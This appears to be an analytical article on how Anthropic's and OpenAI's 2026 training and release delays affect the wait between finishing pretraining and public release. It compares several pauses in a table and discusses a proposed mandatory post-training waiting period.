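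Anthropic's 2026 delay does not lengthen the wait between training and release, because it comes before training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model", moving its start from November to January, a shift of six weeks or more. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the full passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The Associated Press also reported it as a delay to training in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

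Starting pretraining later delays every subsequent date by the same amount. Suppose pretraining takes 12 weeks and everything after it takes ten. If the lab starts on 20 November, pretraining ends on 12 February and the model is released on 23 April. If it starts on 1 January, pretraining ends on 26 March and the model is released on 4 June. Customers get the model six weeks later, but still ten weeks after pretraining ends. The delay therefore lengthens the gap between Anthropic's model generations but not the pre-release interval, however it is measured.

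The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic had also delayed releases. In a separate passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches after finding that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. He gave no end date, since the pause depends on when the filters improve. Unlike the six weeks, this pause directly lengthens the wait for any finished model Anthropic is holding.

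Amodei mentioned a third delay, to the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. If the wait is measured from when staff begin practical use, letting them in two weeks later without moving the launch date shortens the measured wait by two weeks, even though the company has become more cautious.

| Delay | Wait from end of pretraining to general release | Wait from final checkpoint to general release |
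|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | up to two weeks longer for models then in post-training | unchanged |
| OpenAI's September halt to training and evaluation | up to 11 days longer for models past pretraining | longer only for finished models still awaiting evaluation |
| The staggered launch of GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 13 days longer | up to 13 days longer |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | longer, by an unknown amount | longer, by an unknown amount |
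| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | unchanged | unchanged |

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Mathur. Such a wait would slow the next generation of models but not the release of the current one, so a lab could sell a model to customers before its own researchers were allowed to use it to build the successor.

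Such a law would also need to define precisely when training ends, so that the 60 to 90 days have a clear starting point. If it required labs to report that date, outsiders would finally have a comparable date for every frontier model.

### Was the six-week delay costly?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be larger than it looks. Ortutay reported that METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did the previous year. However, Amodei wrote in a note to the essay that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

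One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay could even shorten that model's wait for release, because chips reserved for pretraining would be free for its post-training. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception.

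Staff changes at Anthropic suggest that the slowdown was real. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other factors may have affected the price that day.

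OpenAI's proposal of the same day would also make developers wait earlier in the process. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, starting with reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer that met such a standard before training a model could still launch it within weeks of finishing training.

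### Did routine releases stay fast?

Labs kept releasing other models while their strongest ones were delayed. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model for office work and coding, on the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It released the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Rosalind, a life-science model that it offers only to vetted users.

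Google does not seem to have slowed, even with its top models. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the first came out on 15 October, the average gap was about 11 days. Freedom Bunker mocked Amodei's proposals and used Google as a contrast, so it is a weak source for how cautious Google was, though the launch dates are easy to check. Frequent launches also don't show that Google released each model soon after training it.

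Sonnet 5.5 suggests why a mid-range model can stay on schedule. According to 吕, its hacking abilities had come close to those of stronger models, so Anthropic gave it cybersecurity protections it had already built for them. These limit high-risk requests and pass some to other models. Building protections like these for the first time can delay a launch, but reusing them should take much less time. If that pattern holds, the longest delays will affect whichever model first needs a new kind of protection.

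However, the difference between routine and frontier releases is less clear than it looks. GPT-6.1 Astra's number suggests an update, and OpenAI had planned to release it soon after its predecessor, but it failed a check that the company might once have expected an update to pass easily. Anthropic was still updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in the months before Amodei's essay. Delays seem to depend more on what a model can do than on whether its developer counts it as an update.

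The known delays are also small compared with the earlier shortening. GPT-5.5 probably reached the public at least 105 days sooner after pretraining than GPT-4 did. A model held up by both OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day halt would have been delayed by 25 days, less than a quarter of that reduction. Anthropic's open-ended pause and any permanent effect of OpenAI's staged reviews could add further delay.

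These delays do not reverse earlier cuts in testing either. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of the added time securing training systems, improving filters and monitoring their own models. These tasks made up little of the known work on GPT-4 in 2022. It will be unclear whether testers also got more time until more dates for their access are published.

An average wait calculated in early December 2026 would also leave out GPT-6.1 Astra and the models Anthropic was still holding back. If those models launch in 2027, their long waits will count towards that year's average, and the slowdown will seem to have started a year later than it did.
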